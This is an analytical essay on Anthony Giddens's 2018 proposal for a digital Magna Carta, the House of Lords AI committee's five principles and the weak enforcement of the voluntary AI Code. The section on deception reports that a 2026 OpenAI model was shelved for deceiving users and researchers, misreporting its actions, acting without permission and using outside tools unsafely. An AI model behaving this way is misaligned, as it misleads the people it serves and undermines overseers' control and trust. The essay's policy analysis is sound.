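# Anthony Giddens's call for a digital Magna Carta

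## What Giddens argued in 2018 and where the argument came from

In 2018 the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called for "a Magna Carta for the digital age," a charter of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that would limit the power of large technology companies and protect the rights of citizens. The name refers to the charter of liberties that rebellious English barons forced on King John in 1215. Giddens had taken part in a long inquiry into AI by a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, and he made the proposal in a short essay just after the inquiry finished.

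Giddens made his name with the theory of structuration, which explains social life without giving primacy to either individual action or social structure. On its page *Anthony Giddens*, the Berggruen Institute credits him with more than 30 books, including *The Third Way* (1998), a programme for centre-left politics. He is a former director of the London School of Economics (LSE) and entered the House of Lords as a Labour life peer.

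### The inquiry and the two texts

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 and asked its thirteen members to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Such a committee takes evidence and makes recommendations, but it cannot make law or give orders to a company. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018. Among other things, it recommended an AI Code, a voluntary code of conduct for every sector, based on five principles.

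Giddens's essay *A Magna Carta for the digital age* (2018) appeared in The WorldPost, a partnership of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post. Giddens had once sat on The WorldPost's advisory council. The archived copy of the essay has no date, but it probably came out in late April or early May. The editor Nathan Gardels introduced it in a roundup of the week's articles, *Artificial intelligence will sharpen the East-West divide*, where he described the committee's report as just released.

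Giddens writes much of the essay as "we", meaning the committee, so it is easy to mistake who proposed what. The committee agreed the report and its AI Code, but Giddens alone signed the essay, and the comparison of companies to kings is his. Gardels confused the report with the essay when he told readers that the report itself "calls for a global charter to govern the digital age". The committee actually recommended a voluntary code and a summit at which governments might agree on something wider.

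The site Creatori di futuro has reposted an Italian version, *Una Magna Carta per l'era digitale*. The repost gives no author, newspaper or date, so the original place of publication is unidentified. It is plainly the same piece, because it follows the English closely and its writer is also a member of the Lords committee. It differs in a few places, and two of the differences sharpen the argument.

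### The argument

Giddens starts by comparing the power of the big technology companies to that of kings. England adopted Magna Carta to stop kings from abusing their power, and he argues that these companies need a charter too. In the Italian version, he adds that we are their subjects, and that their power over us comes from our personal data, which they collect and manipulate for good and bad purposes. He doesn't identify any subjects in the English version.

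Giddens then divides the history of AI into three phases. Governments and universities dominated the field from Alan Turing's computing work in the Second World War until the late 1980s. Then Silicon Valley took over, with the motto "move fast and break things". In the Italian version, Giddens ties this change to the collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1989, after which, he writes, market forces had free rein all over the world. On this account, the companies owed their freedom to the politics of the period rather than to the technology, so different politics could take it away. He argues that the state and the wider public must return in the third phase, which was beginning as he wrote.

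Giddens argues for the state's return because, by the time the profound harms of digital technology surfaced, a new wave of machine learning was already arriving. For years, everyone had focused on the technology's benefits, such as links between distant scholars, large-scale analysis of the genetic code and the convenience of shopping online. He says governments must now repair past mistakes without stifling innovation, and also handle the new wave early, before it can "rush willy-nilly through our lives". He calls a charter of citizens' rights and liberties "the place to start".

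The best part of Giddens's argument is its case for acting early. If a technology's harms appear only after it has spread, a government that waits for proof will usually act too late. The familiar problem with acting early is that the government does not yet know what to forbid. A charter of general principles is a reasonable answer, since people can agree on principles before they know the particular harms, although the principles will be vague.

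Giddens's choice of harms is weaker. The chief one he names is a threat to "the very tissue of democracy" from online movements that have challenged or even displaced mainstream parties. This is bad for those parties, but whether it is bad for democracy depends on the movement. New parties pushed out old ones long before the internet, as Labour did to the Liberals in the 1920s. The movements also acted for themselves, using the companies' services, whereas a king who seizes land is directly responsible. Other people likewise used these services to spread the fake news that Giddens says Russia has weaponized. A charter that restrained only the companies' own conduct would reach such harms indirectly at best.

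The dates are also doubtful, because they fit the internet business better than AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology companies and international law, traces the kind of machine learning behind systems like ChatGPT to publicly funded universities. Industry did take over, but later than Giddens says. By 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracks. If anything, a later date helps his conclusion, since it would mean that AI had only recently begun to concentrate in private hands in 2018 and was still doing so.

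The WorldPost had its own three-phase scheme for technological revolutions in general. Noema's *The 'techlash' is shaping the next phase of the digital revolution* describes a liberating breakthrough, then a reaction against abuses by the pioneers who have become the new masters, and finally a new governing order. The article expresses hope that this order is already forming. Giddens's version is more demanding because governments have to bring about the last phase.

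### Earlier forms of the demand

Parts of the argument predate the committee. LSE's *Sociology and the Digital Revolution* summarises a 2015 lecture in which Giddens described that revolution as the integration of the internet, supercomputers and robotics, with supercomputers playing the leading role. He thought it was arguably the greatest period of innovation in history and should not be treated as just "tech". He wanted sociologists to track its consequences for everyday life and for their discipline, but the summary includes no call to restrain anyone.

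On 7 September 2017 the Lords debated a motion from Martha Lane-Fox, an internet entrepreneur and peer, on the public's understanding of digital technology. In the *Digital Understanding Debate*, Giddens called for the huge digital corporations to be made answerable to democratic processes quickly. He said they had invaded people's lives and kept enormous amounts of data on everyone. He also wanted designers to favour machines that extend human abilities over machines that replace people, and he wanted to preserve direct human contact, or restore it where automated voices had replaced it.

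The speech mentions neither kings nor a charter. The committee was then little more than two months old, so the demand for accountability can hardly have come from its evidence. The inquiry seems to have given Giddens a set of principles and a list of policies to add to that demand. The essay omits his other two points, the choice between extending and replacing people and the value of human contact. Lane-Fox's distinction between digital skills and digital understanding, which Giddens praised in the debate, is part of the charter's principle on education.

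### What the barons won

King John had lost an expensive war in France and had demanded heavy payments from the English barons to fund it. In 1215 a group of them renounced their allegiance, took London, and in June made him accept terms at Runnymede. Most of Magna Carta's sixty-odd clauses dealt with landholders' grievances, such as the fees a baron's heir had to pay, the treatment of widows, and certain levies, which the king could now raise only with the "common counsel" of the realm. Some clauses applied more widely, including the king's promise not to imprison or dispossess any free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or by the law of the land. But much of the population was not free and gained little from that promise.

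The settlement, which empowered twenty-five barons to hold the king to his word, lasted about ten weeks. Pope Innocent III annulled it in August at John's request, and civil war followed. John died the next year. The regents for his young son, Henry III, reissued the charter in a shorter form to win the barons back. Henry granted it again in 1225 in return for a tax, and that version endured in law. It became famous as a charter of everyone's liberty only later. Mason (2017), in *The Magna Carta is a declaration of economic rights*, credits that reading to the English revolutionaries of the seventeenth century, who adapted the charter to their needs.

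Giddens's statement that "England adopted the Magna Carta" leaves out most of what happened. The fuller story is partly encouraging for him. The charter began as a self-interested bargain and collapsed within one summer, but it grew into a real limit on rulers because later governments reissued it and later generations read more into it. A modest first charter for AI might develop in the same way.

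The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta had castles and soldiers, and nobody in 2018 was in a similar position with the technology companies. Users are numerous and unorganised. States and rival companies have comparable strength, but either might bargain mainly for themselves, as the barons did.

### Are companies like kings?

Two differences between a company and a medieval king seem to weaken the comparison. Parliaments can and do pass laws that bind Google, while John was subject to no legislature. Users can also close their accounts, an option John's subjects did not have. Giddens partly concedes the point about law when he notes that the committee's proposals draw on European Union legislation, much of which was then passing into British law, so the companies already had rules to follow.

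The best reply on legislatures is that they can have legal authority over technology companies without controlling them in practice. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, governments outside the European Union have hesitated to write new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. When they tried to use existing antitrust and intellectual property law, the companies' lawyers outmatched theirs. The review essay compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which by its figures controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. The modern firms have less economic and military power, but arguably more cultural and political influence.

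The East India Company would probably have been a better comparison for Giddens to use than King John. It was a private business that came to govern millions of people who had no say in it. Although Parliament had full authority over the company all along, it did not begin to regulate it seriously until 1773, and it took over the company's Indian territories only in 1858, 85 years later.

In *Public Actors Without Public Values*, Taylor (2021) argues that people increasingly cannot opt out of dealing with technology firms. Taylor also argues that the firms' power over people through data is too large and one-sided, and that private companies are playing a growing part in public governance. Taylor suggests that where people can no longer opt out, we may have to hold companies to public-sector standards.

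Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, give the example of the National Health Service (NHS) and its contract with the data company Palantir, initially worth £330 million and later, by some reports, potentially £500 million. Patients cannot choose whose software the NHS runs on, though they can delete a social media account. Gane and Burrows describe how a company installs its system, the institution comes to depend on it, and democratic oversight arrives only once the monopoly exists. This offers an explanation, missing from Giddens's essay, of why harms surface late. Their point about dependence does not require their larger thesis that a libertarian political project lies behind the arrangement, which they acknowledge rests on shared ideas rather than proven causes.

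These points make the comparison persuasive for what technology companies do in hospitals, welfare offices and other places where citizens have no alternative supplier. It is much less persuasive for online shopping, which Giddens counts among the benefits.

Some legal scholars object to the constitutional vocabulary itself. "Digital constitutionalism" is their field's name for work that applies constitutional ideas, such as rights and limits on power, to digital technology. The article *Against Digital Constitutionalism* criticizes this work for neglecting the long history of private corporations and for implying that the trouble comes from an absence of law, when existing law may be a major cause. This objection applies to Giddens's comparison of technology companies to King John. Unlike John, who did not owe his crown to a statute, a technology company owes its legal existence to company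 law and much of its wealth to intellectual property law. If those laws helped make the companies so powerful, amending them might achieve more than adding a charter.

Yilma, in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, reports critics who deplore the use of constitutional language for schemes that amount to regulation or even self-regulation. Giddens is open to this criticism because the principles in his charter are meant to form the basis of an AI Code that the committee wanted to be voluntary. He can fairly answer that his essay also asks for "radical intervention" against the companies' data monopoly, meaning their control of data that competitors and public bodies cannot obtain.

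### Other charters for the digital age

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, invoked Magna Carta before Giddens did. He made the comparison in 2014, when the web turned 25, and presented it to a general audience in *A Magna Carta for the web*. York University's *The Future of Rights* describes his proposal as a digital bill of rights that would keep the web open and innovative and protect human rights. His subject was the web, not AI, and he was concerned with governments at least as much as companies, since Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies the year before. He also hoped that web users would help draft the principles, country by country. A later manifesto of his, reported in Creatori di futuro's *Internet deve essere al servizio del bene pubblico*, is closer to Giddens's position. In it he argues that officials should step in when private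 interests threaten the public good, and that companies should not pursue short-term profit at the expense of human rights or democracy.

Even Giddens's title had a precedent. For Magna Carta's 800th anniversary in 2015, the British Library invited the public to vote on 500 clauses, written by 3,000 young people, for a new Magna Carta "for the digital age". Four of the ten winning clauses opposed censorship, two demanded freedom of speech and three called for equal access, according to The Week's *What the internet forgets about the Magna Carta*. Most of these clauses concern the freedom to speak and take part, whereas Giddens was concerned with who holds the data.

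The closest forerunner in subject is a 2017 proposal by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, *A Magna Carta for inclusivity and fairness in the global AI Economy*. A version also appeared as the World Economic Forum's *To live in harmony with AI we must create a modern Magna Carta*. Groth and colleagues see "the intelligent machine" itself as the new ruler. They worry that a system which learns from people's past behaviour will confine them to it, sort them into groups of the like-minded, and discriminate against those whom statistical averages serve badly. They treat companies mainly as a source of bias. For instance, they ask whether a medical AI that technology firms, hospitals and insurers built together would act in the patient's interest or put financial returns first.

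Groth and colleagues propose a global charter of rights that many parties would write together. That is arguably closer to what happened at Runnymede, where the king was a party to the negotiations, but it would presumably let the companies help draft the limits on themselves. In Giddens's plan, a parliamentary committee states the principles, governments and public agencies turn them into practical measures, and the code develops at home and abroad. Groth and colleagues also left the content of the rights for others to settle, whereas Giddens already had a list of five principles.

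## The five principles and what they would require

The charter's five principles come from paragraph 417 of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), not from Giddens himself. The committee offered them as a starting point for the AI Code. According to Middleton (2018), in *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing*, committee member Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, presented ten commandments for AI at a London policy seminar on 27 February, two weeks before the report went to print. Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'* gives the full list, and five of the ten closely match the committee's principles. Croft may have supplied the committee's wording or borrowed from its drafts.

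Giddens shortened the committee's text in some places and added to it in others.

| Principle | Committee's report | Giddens's essay | Who would owe the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | AI "should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity" | AI should "be developed for the common good" | AI developers, to nobody in particular |
| Intelligibility and fairness | AI should be intelligible and fair | The same, but users must "easily understand the terms" on which others use their personal data | Report: whoever deploys a system, to the people it affects. Essay: whoever collects data, to users |
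| Privacy | Nobody should use AI to "diminish the data rights or privacy" of individuals, families or communities | AI should "respect rights to privacy" | Whoever uses AI, to the people in the data |
| Education | All citizens have "the right to be educated" so that they can flourish alongside AI | AI should "be grounded in far-reaching changes to education" | The state, to citizens (report) or students (essay) |
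| No power to hurt, destroy or deceive | AI should never have this power over human beings if it is "autonomous" | The same | Designers and users of AI, including armed forces, to everyone |

Neither text says who owes these duties, so the last column gives only the most likely reading. This is a weakness in the essay. Giddens promises a charter that protects citizens' liberties against companies, but the subject of every item on his list is AI, which cannot owe a duty to anyone. He writes that AI should "be developed" for the common good and "never be given" certain powers, but not who develops it or gives it powers. In Magna Carta, by contrast, the king himself made the promises. If a hospital used a faulty AI system, the hospital, the supplier and the health ministry could each say that the duty belonged to one of the others. The committee's wording has the same gap, but it matters less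 because an organisation that signed up to the AI Code would be accepting the duties itself.

### The common good

The principle that AI should serve the common good rules out very little, since any company can say that its products benefit the public. The committee added "and benefit of humanity", which at least makes clear that the good of one country is not enough.

Croft's commandments had more substance than the five principles. He wanted AI to reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity, and to enhance human labour and creativity rather than replace them. He also wanted governments to direct the best research toward humanity's most urgent problems. None of these aims is in the five principles, although Giddens shared Croft's view on human labour and repeated it in the Lords in November 2018, during the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*.

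### Intelligibility and fairness

Both texts require AI to be intelligible, but in different senses. Giddens means that users must understand what a company will do with their personal data, while the committee's report requires that people be able to understand the AI system itself. If a bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, Giddens's version would let her find out what the bank does with her data, while the committee's would let her find out why the bank refused her. That explanation would be much more useful to her, but much harder to provide.

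The Italian version on Creatori di futuro lists intelligibility and fairness without explaining either, so only the English text narrows the principle. Giddens may just have wanted an example that newspaper readers would recognise.

The committee described two ways to make AI intelligible. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how a system works, for instance by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision. The committee concluded that full technical transparency is difficult, and possibly impossible, for some systems. Deep neural networks pass information through so many layers of processing that even their developers cannot always tell which factors produced a result. The committee therefore preferred explainability for most purposes, but wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems where safety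 is critical, even if those systems are less accurate.

Paragraph 105 contains one of the strictest demands in the report. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Where this is not yet possible, deployment may have to wait. The demand went further than European law. Witnesses found a right to an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but it covered only fully automated decisions, while paragraph 105 makes no exception for decisions that are partly automated. The researcher Michael Veale told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. More often, a person decides with the help of software, as in detecting child abuse.

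Giddens's explanation also leaves out what fairness would require. The committee was worried about systems that learn from unrepresentative or prejudiced records. For example, a system trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the interviewers' prejudices when it screens job applicants. One witness cited investigations which found that COMPAS, software that rates defendants for American courts, commonly overestimated the risk that black defendants would reoffend and underestimated the risk for white defendants. A defendant could understand the terms of data use perfectly and still receive an unfair score. The committee wanted a publicly funded competition to produce tools for auditing training data.

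The government objected to the breadth of paragraph 105. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) agreed that transparency is important but argued that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI. It added that transparency is prohibitively difficult for some deep learning. Its main example was health, where it said many of the most important uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, so a strict rule could deny patients an important part of their care.

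The committee had already heard similar arguments. Some witnesses said that restricting AI to techniques people fully understand would limit what it could do, and others said that human decisions are often impenetrable too. Researchers from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems on the basis of standardised tests, regardless of how the systems work internally. The committee replied that AI cannot become a trusted part of society unless it is intelligible. It accepted that this might reduce accuracy somewhat and delay some uses.

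The government and the committee were closer than they sounded. The government warned against too much transparency, but the committee had already given up on full transparency for most uses. The health department proposed explaining how heavily an algorithm weighs its inputs, and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A bank could tell the applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned £3,000 more. This is a kind of explanation, though perhaps not a full and satisfactory one. The real dispute was over whether to use a system before its decisions could be explained well enough.

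Paragraph 105 applies the same rule to diagnosis, courts, welfare benefits and loans. The government has the better case on diagnosis, and the committee has the better case on the other three. Doctors can check a diagnostic system against what later happens to patients, and most patients would probably prefer accuracy to a good explanation. A defendant or benefit claimant needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to appeal it, and later events often won't show whether the decision was right.

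*Algorithms* (Giddens, 2020), from a later Lords debate on public-sector decisions, describes a disease control centre in China that used AI to cut its genetic analysis of the coronavirus from many days to 30 minutes, although nobody knew exactly how the system did it. Giddens asked how anyone could hold such opaque systems accountable, and said the problem went far beyond correcting a few biased algorithms. His example somewhat supports the government's side, since few people would have wanted the centre to wait for an explanation.

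### Privacy and control of data

Giddens reduces the committee's principle on privacy to four words. The original also covers "data rights", and it protects families and communities as well as individuals. Both omissions matter, because data rights include powers that have little to do with secrecy, such as moving one's data to another company, and because data about one person often reveals something about others. For example, a woman who sends a DNA sample to a testing company also discloses a good deal about her brothers without their consent.

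Giddens partly makes up for this when he says the committee wants people to have "greater personal control over their data". One of the committee's models was Open Banking. Since January 2018, British banks have had to let customers share their financial data with other companies, such as budgeting apps, and nobody may share it without the customer's express permission. The committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, to look into similar schemes outside finance.

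Individual control has limited effect. Many people agree to whatever a form asks, and one patient who withdraws her records barely changes a dataset of millions. Data trusts, in which organisations share data on agreed terms with defined rights and duties, might do more. The government took the idea from a 2017 review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who meant a repeatable set of agreements rather than a new legal body. Pesenti told the committee that the scheme would start with trial agreements, which might yield a template. Eventually, a website that collected someone's data would not own it but would put it in a trust, where she could see how others would use it.

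The committee noticed that, under these plans, people whose data went into a trust would have no influence over its decisions. It recommended representing them through regular consultation, personal data representatives or some other means. Giddens asks for "direct citizen representation and consultation", which is slightly stronger, because the committee's wording would allow a trust to consult people without ever giving them a seat. Neither text gives the representatives a veto. The government promised only to consider how to represent the "individuals and organisations concerned", and the organisations would presumably include the companies.

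Giddens's example is the NHS, which he says must reconcile patients' privacy with medical research and the exchange of data between specialists. In an earlier scandal, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital trust had broken data protection law. The committee heard that some public services were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable. With a data trust, the hospital and the company would agree beforehand which records to share, for what purpose, and who would answer for any misuse. Patients' representatives would have a say in the terms.

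The committee was also concerned about price, which Giddens does not mention. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch warned that public bodies such as the NHS might give their data to AI companies for nothing, and that the companies might then hold them "to ransom" when selling them the finished systems. The committee wanted the Information Commissioner to have powers to review the terms of significant data deals, which gives the common good a more practical meaning than the principle does.

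### The data monopoly

Giddens exaggerates what the committee said in his boldest sentence about the companies. He writes that the committee "calls for radical intervention" to help "break down" the digital corporations' data monopoly, and the Italian version uses *smantellare*, which means to dismantle. In paragraph 129 of its report, the committee only urges the government and the competition authority to "review proactively" the use and "potential monopolisation" of data. It begins that paragraph by welcoming the companies' investment in Britain, and the harm it mentions there is to British AI start-ups, not to citizens.

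More charitably, Giddens may have been summing up several proposals. The committee says in its summary that someone must stop large companies from becoming "overly powerful", and some of its other ideas would weaken their hold on data by letting small firms build products on public datasets and letting customers take their records to a rival. But these measures would leave the companies' own stores of data largely intact, because a company usually keeps a copy when a customer moves her data.

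Witnesses disagreed about whether there was a monopoly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said there was not, because people who give their data to one company can give it again to another. This is true of a name and address, but much less true of ten years of web searches, which a new competitor cannot easily collect. The committee thought that dominance in data could build up quickly and that smaller rivals would struggle to match it. It conceded in a footnote that the market looked more like an oligopoly than a monopoly, because there were several such companies.

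In November 2018, Giddens told the Lords that the large digital corporations "must be brought to heel". He came closer to proposing a policy that might do this in 2020, when he described a Californian proposal for public data banks. These would combine the companies' data with public data and give companies incentives to hand over more. This would end the companies' exclusive control of any data they handed over, but a company could refuse the incentives and keep its most valuable data.

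### Education

The committee's principle on education is the only one of its five that states a right, and it gives that right to all citizens. Giddens turns it into a reform of teaching, in which schools and universities should use digital resources and students should learn to think critically online as well as acquire digital skills. The change matters most to adults, because the committee expected many jobs to disappear and retraining to become "a lifelong necessity". Giddens's version offers nothing to a 50-year-old who loses her job to AI, because she is not a student.

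In both versions, the duty falls mainly on the state, which funds schools and retraining. That is sensible policy, but it looks strange in a charter against corporate power. It might help the companies, which could blame the victims of a misleading service for not being critical enough. Giddens's version has the advantage that a minister could carry it out. A court would struggle to decide whether a government had enabled someone to flourish "emotionally" alongside AI, as the committee's wording requires.

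### Autonomous weapons

The ban on AI that can hurt, destroy or deceive people is the strictest of the five principles because it contains the word "never". How much it forbids depends on what "autonomous" means.

Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry said no such weapon existed, so under this definition the principle forbade no existing weapon. The principle might forbid a good deal under the United States' definition, which covered any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales told the committee that Israel's Harpy drone could loiter over an area and decide which target to attack, and that armed forces had already used it in conflict. But the roboticist Noel Sharkey thought the Harpy was too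 simple to count as an autonomous weapon.

The committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries' within eight months. It took no position on an international ban, which the government opposed, although the committee's own principle, taken literally, is a ban. The committee admitted that it had not studied military AI in depth.

Giddens didn't press for a ban in the Lords either. In April 2018, he said that AI was "stuffed with risks and dangers", including weapons. In November, he warned that people would be "in real trouble" if weapons escaped their direct control, and asked about American research into weapons that keep humans in the loop. Keeping humans in the loop is a weaker demand than the charter's. With the Patriot missile system, for example, a person is in the loop but, as Sharkey pointed out, has only a brief period to veto the machine's decision.

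### Deception by current models

The committee may have added deception late. Croft's February version covered only the power to hurt or destroy, though another of his commandments said that AI should not subvert truth. In its web summary, *AI in the UK*, the committee linked the principle to people who use AI to mislead the public. But the wording is about AI that itself deceives, and taken literally it would forbid some fairly harmless deception. For example, the committee's report opens with an imagined day in which a bank customer talks to "Sarah" on the phone before realising that Sarah is software, and does not particularly mind.

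A more serious case arose in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed safety was the reason. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, added that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

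The committee deserves credit for including deception eight years earlier, but its principle does not fit this case very well. As far as anyone has reported, nobody meant to give GPT-6.1 Astra the power to deceive, and OpenAI discovered the problem by testing the finished model. A useful rule would require companies to run such tests. "Never" is also an impractical standard. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month and which presumably also deceives users sometimes. Applied literally, the principle would have kept both models off the market. Someone has to decide how much deception is tolerable, and in this case OpenAI did.

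### General AI and existential risk

The charter has no principle on keeping AI under human control, probably because neither Giddens nor the committee expected AI to become powerful enough to need one. The committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". In November 2018, Giddens agreed with the committee that deep learning was not leading to general AI, by which he meant AI that "mimics or surpasses human intelligence". He also thought there were "good logical reasons why this will never happen", but didn't say what they were.

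By July 2023, Giddens was less sure. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he said that he did "not wholly agree" with Geoffrey Hinton and other distinguished scientists who had called generative AI an existential threat to humanity (Giddens, 2023). He allowed that machines might replicate human consciousness and even improve on it in some sense, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier "never". But he objected that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. He expected human beings and intelligent machines to merge progressively, and saw little way to reverse this.

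This does not answer Hinton. A machine that is very capable and acts against people's wishes is dangerous even if it cannot replace universities and scientific journals. GPT-6.1 Astra was no threat to humanity, but it was a step towards such a machine in both respects. OpenAI had planned to put the same model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to Zeff, it was better than earlier models at completing challenging tasks without human help, and the company expects future models to be more capable still. Giddens's definition of general AI includes systems that merely mimic human intelligence, and by that definition his "never" has already turned out to be wrong.

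A charter written in late 2026 would need a principle that AI must stay within the authority its users have given it. The ban on hurting, destroying or deceiving people does not cover this, because a model could openly use a service without permission and do none of those things.

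## Who would enforce the charter

Giddens does not say in his essay who would enforce the charter. He writes only that it can "frame practical interventions by governments and other public agencies". He does not mention that the AI Code would be voluntary, or that the committee had decided against a general law on AI. The only mechanism proposed is the fairly weak one the committee sketched near the end of its report.

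### How the AI Code would work

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found many ethical principles already in circulation, including some from IBM, Sage, SAP and Nvidia. Nobody coordinated them, and it was unclear whether anyone followed them. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how the company made sure its staff complied, he struggled to answer, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking".

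The committee therefore wanted a single code for public and private organisations that develop or use AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would write it with help from the AI Council, a planned industry body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI. The code would contain the five principles and checklists, with concrete examples, for the people who design and run AI systems. Signatories would have to show that they had considered setting up an ethics board, though they would not have to set one up.

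The committee also suggested the Centre as the outside body that would check whether these organisations kept to the code. The Centre would advise organisations that fell short and, in "more extreme cases", might withdraw its seal of approval, which was meant to be a brand consumers could trust. Losing the seal would be the worst penalty for a company that broke the code. The committee did not propose giving the Centre the power to demand documents, stop a company from using a system or compensate anyone.

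The committee mentioned oversight and the seal only in paragraph 418, as things that "could" happen. In its formal recommendation, in paragraph 420, it asked only that the Centre draw up and promote the code. Promoting a brand also conflicts with policing it, because every withdrawn seal makes the brand look worse. And the code covered public bodies, so the Centre, which the government created and paid for, would have been judging government departments.

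The committee added that the AI Code could later provide the basis for statute, "if and when this is determined to be necessary". It did not say who would decide this or what evidence would be enough. A government that preferred not to legislate could therefore leave the code voluntary indefinitely without contradicting the committee.

### Existing regulators

The committee expected the law to restrain AI through existing regulators. In paragraph 386, it called "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate "at this stage" and said each regulator was best placed to deal with its own sector. Some witnesses, including the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had asked for a new AI regulator. Others thought a new regulator would overlap with existing ones. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that if a law covered only "AI" software, some companies might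 stop calling their software AI. Few witnesses had a clear idea of what a new law should contain.

These were decent reasons not to pass a general AI law in 2018. But without one, enforcement of each of the charter's principles depends on whatever bodies already exist. Privacy has the strongest enforcement, because the Information Commissioner can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking data protection law. Discrimination law covers part of fairness. No regulator enforces the common good, and ministers would oversee their own duty to educate people.

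The committee saw that this arrangement would strain the regulators. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, told it that preparing for the new data protection law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". The committee wanted the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators had enough resources. It also said people must know where to take complaints about AI that are unrelated to data, but it did not say where.

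### The twenty-five barons

The enforcement clause of 1215 was much harsher. In The Magna Carta Project's translation, the barons were to choose twenty-five of their number to hold the king to his promises. If someone showed four of them that the king or his officials had broken the charter, the four would go to the king and demand that he put it right. If he did not do so within forty days, they would take the case to the rest. The twenty-five, deciding by majority if they disagreed, could then seize the king's castles, lands and possessions until he gave way. They had to spare the king, his queen and their children, and to obey him again once he had made amends.

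John formally agreed to all this, but the rebels had left him little choice. He also promised not to get anyone to revoke the charter, and soon broke that promise. A technology company could ignore the AI Code, or presumably sign it and leave later. It would risk only its reputation, whereas John risked losing his castles.

Clause 60 of Magna Carta is a closer match for the AI Code. It required the barons and other lords to treat their own men by the rules they had won from the king, but it contained no means of enforcement. According to The Magna Carta Project, the people who appealed to it most often after 1215 seem to have been kings reminding barons of their duties, so the unenforced rule was mainly useful to those who were already powerful.

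So a code that companies may decline to join cannot live up to the name Magna Carta, at least if the name refers to the charter of 1215. Giddens's proposal is easier to defend by comparison with the later charters. The *Full-text translation of the 1215 edition of Magna Carta* marks the enforcement clause, which relied on twenty-five barons, as omitted from every later reissue. Magna Carta lasted without that clause, partly because kings kept needing money and their subjects could ask for the charter in return, as they did in 1225.

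Technology companies need contracts and public data from governments. The committee wanted the public sector to buy more AI and to open more of its data to developers. When it described the AI Code, it did not suggest limiting these contracts and data to companies that signed, although that would have given companies a strong reason to join without any new law.

### Lynch and Burbidge

Two witnesses disagreed about whether voluntary ethics could work, and the committee reported both views in paragraph 410 without choosing between them. Mike Lynch thought only law would work. He said there was no agreement or precedent on what was acceptable, so different people would answer the open questions differently. Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist, thought good ethics made good business sense because companies that had ethics boards, reviewed their policies and were open about it would attract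 customers more easily than their rivals.

Lynch's conclusion is stronger than the reason he gives for it. If nobody agrees on what is acceptable, Parliament will also struggle to write a law. But Parliament can settle a disagreement by voting and bind the losing side, whereas a voluntary code binds only the companies that accept it.

Burbidge is probably right about some markets. A bank choosing between two suppliers of fraud-detection software might well prefer the one with the seal, since it will share the blame if the software goes wrong. The seal would help customers tell which companies behave well, but they must also be able to take their business elsewhere, and a patient whose hospital has already chosen its software can't. There is also a discouraging precedent in AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for telling people about targeted adverts, which the committee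 called "largely ineffective".

Lynch has the better case about the companies Giddens had in mind. An unknown start-up would gain a lot from a seal of approval, but Google would gain very little from one and lose very little if the Centre took it away.

### What became of the AI Code

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy replied to the committee for the government in June 2018. It agreed outright with the advice in paragraph 386 not to legislate, but put off the AI Code that was supposed to fill the gap. It neither accepted nor rejected the code, and wrote that the Centre would identify "the measures needed" and choose its projects after a public consultation. A few pages later, it used the same two paragraphs to answer all the recommendations about the Centre.

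On 26 April 2018, a minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, told Giddens in the Lords that the Centre's members would advise the government on where regulation was necessary, an early sign that the Centre would be weak. In February 2020, Giddens complained that there was still "rather little detail" about the Centre and asked whether it would have regulatory powers, which he called "pretty important".

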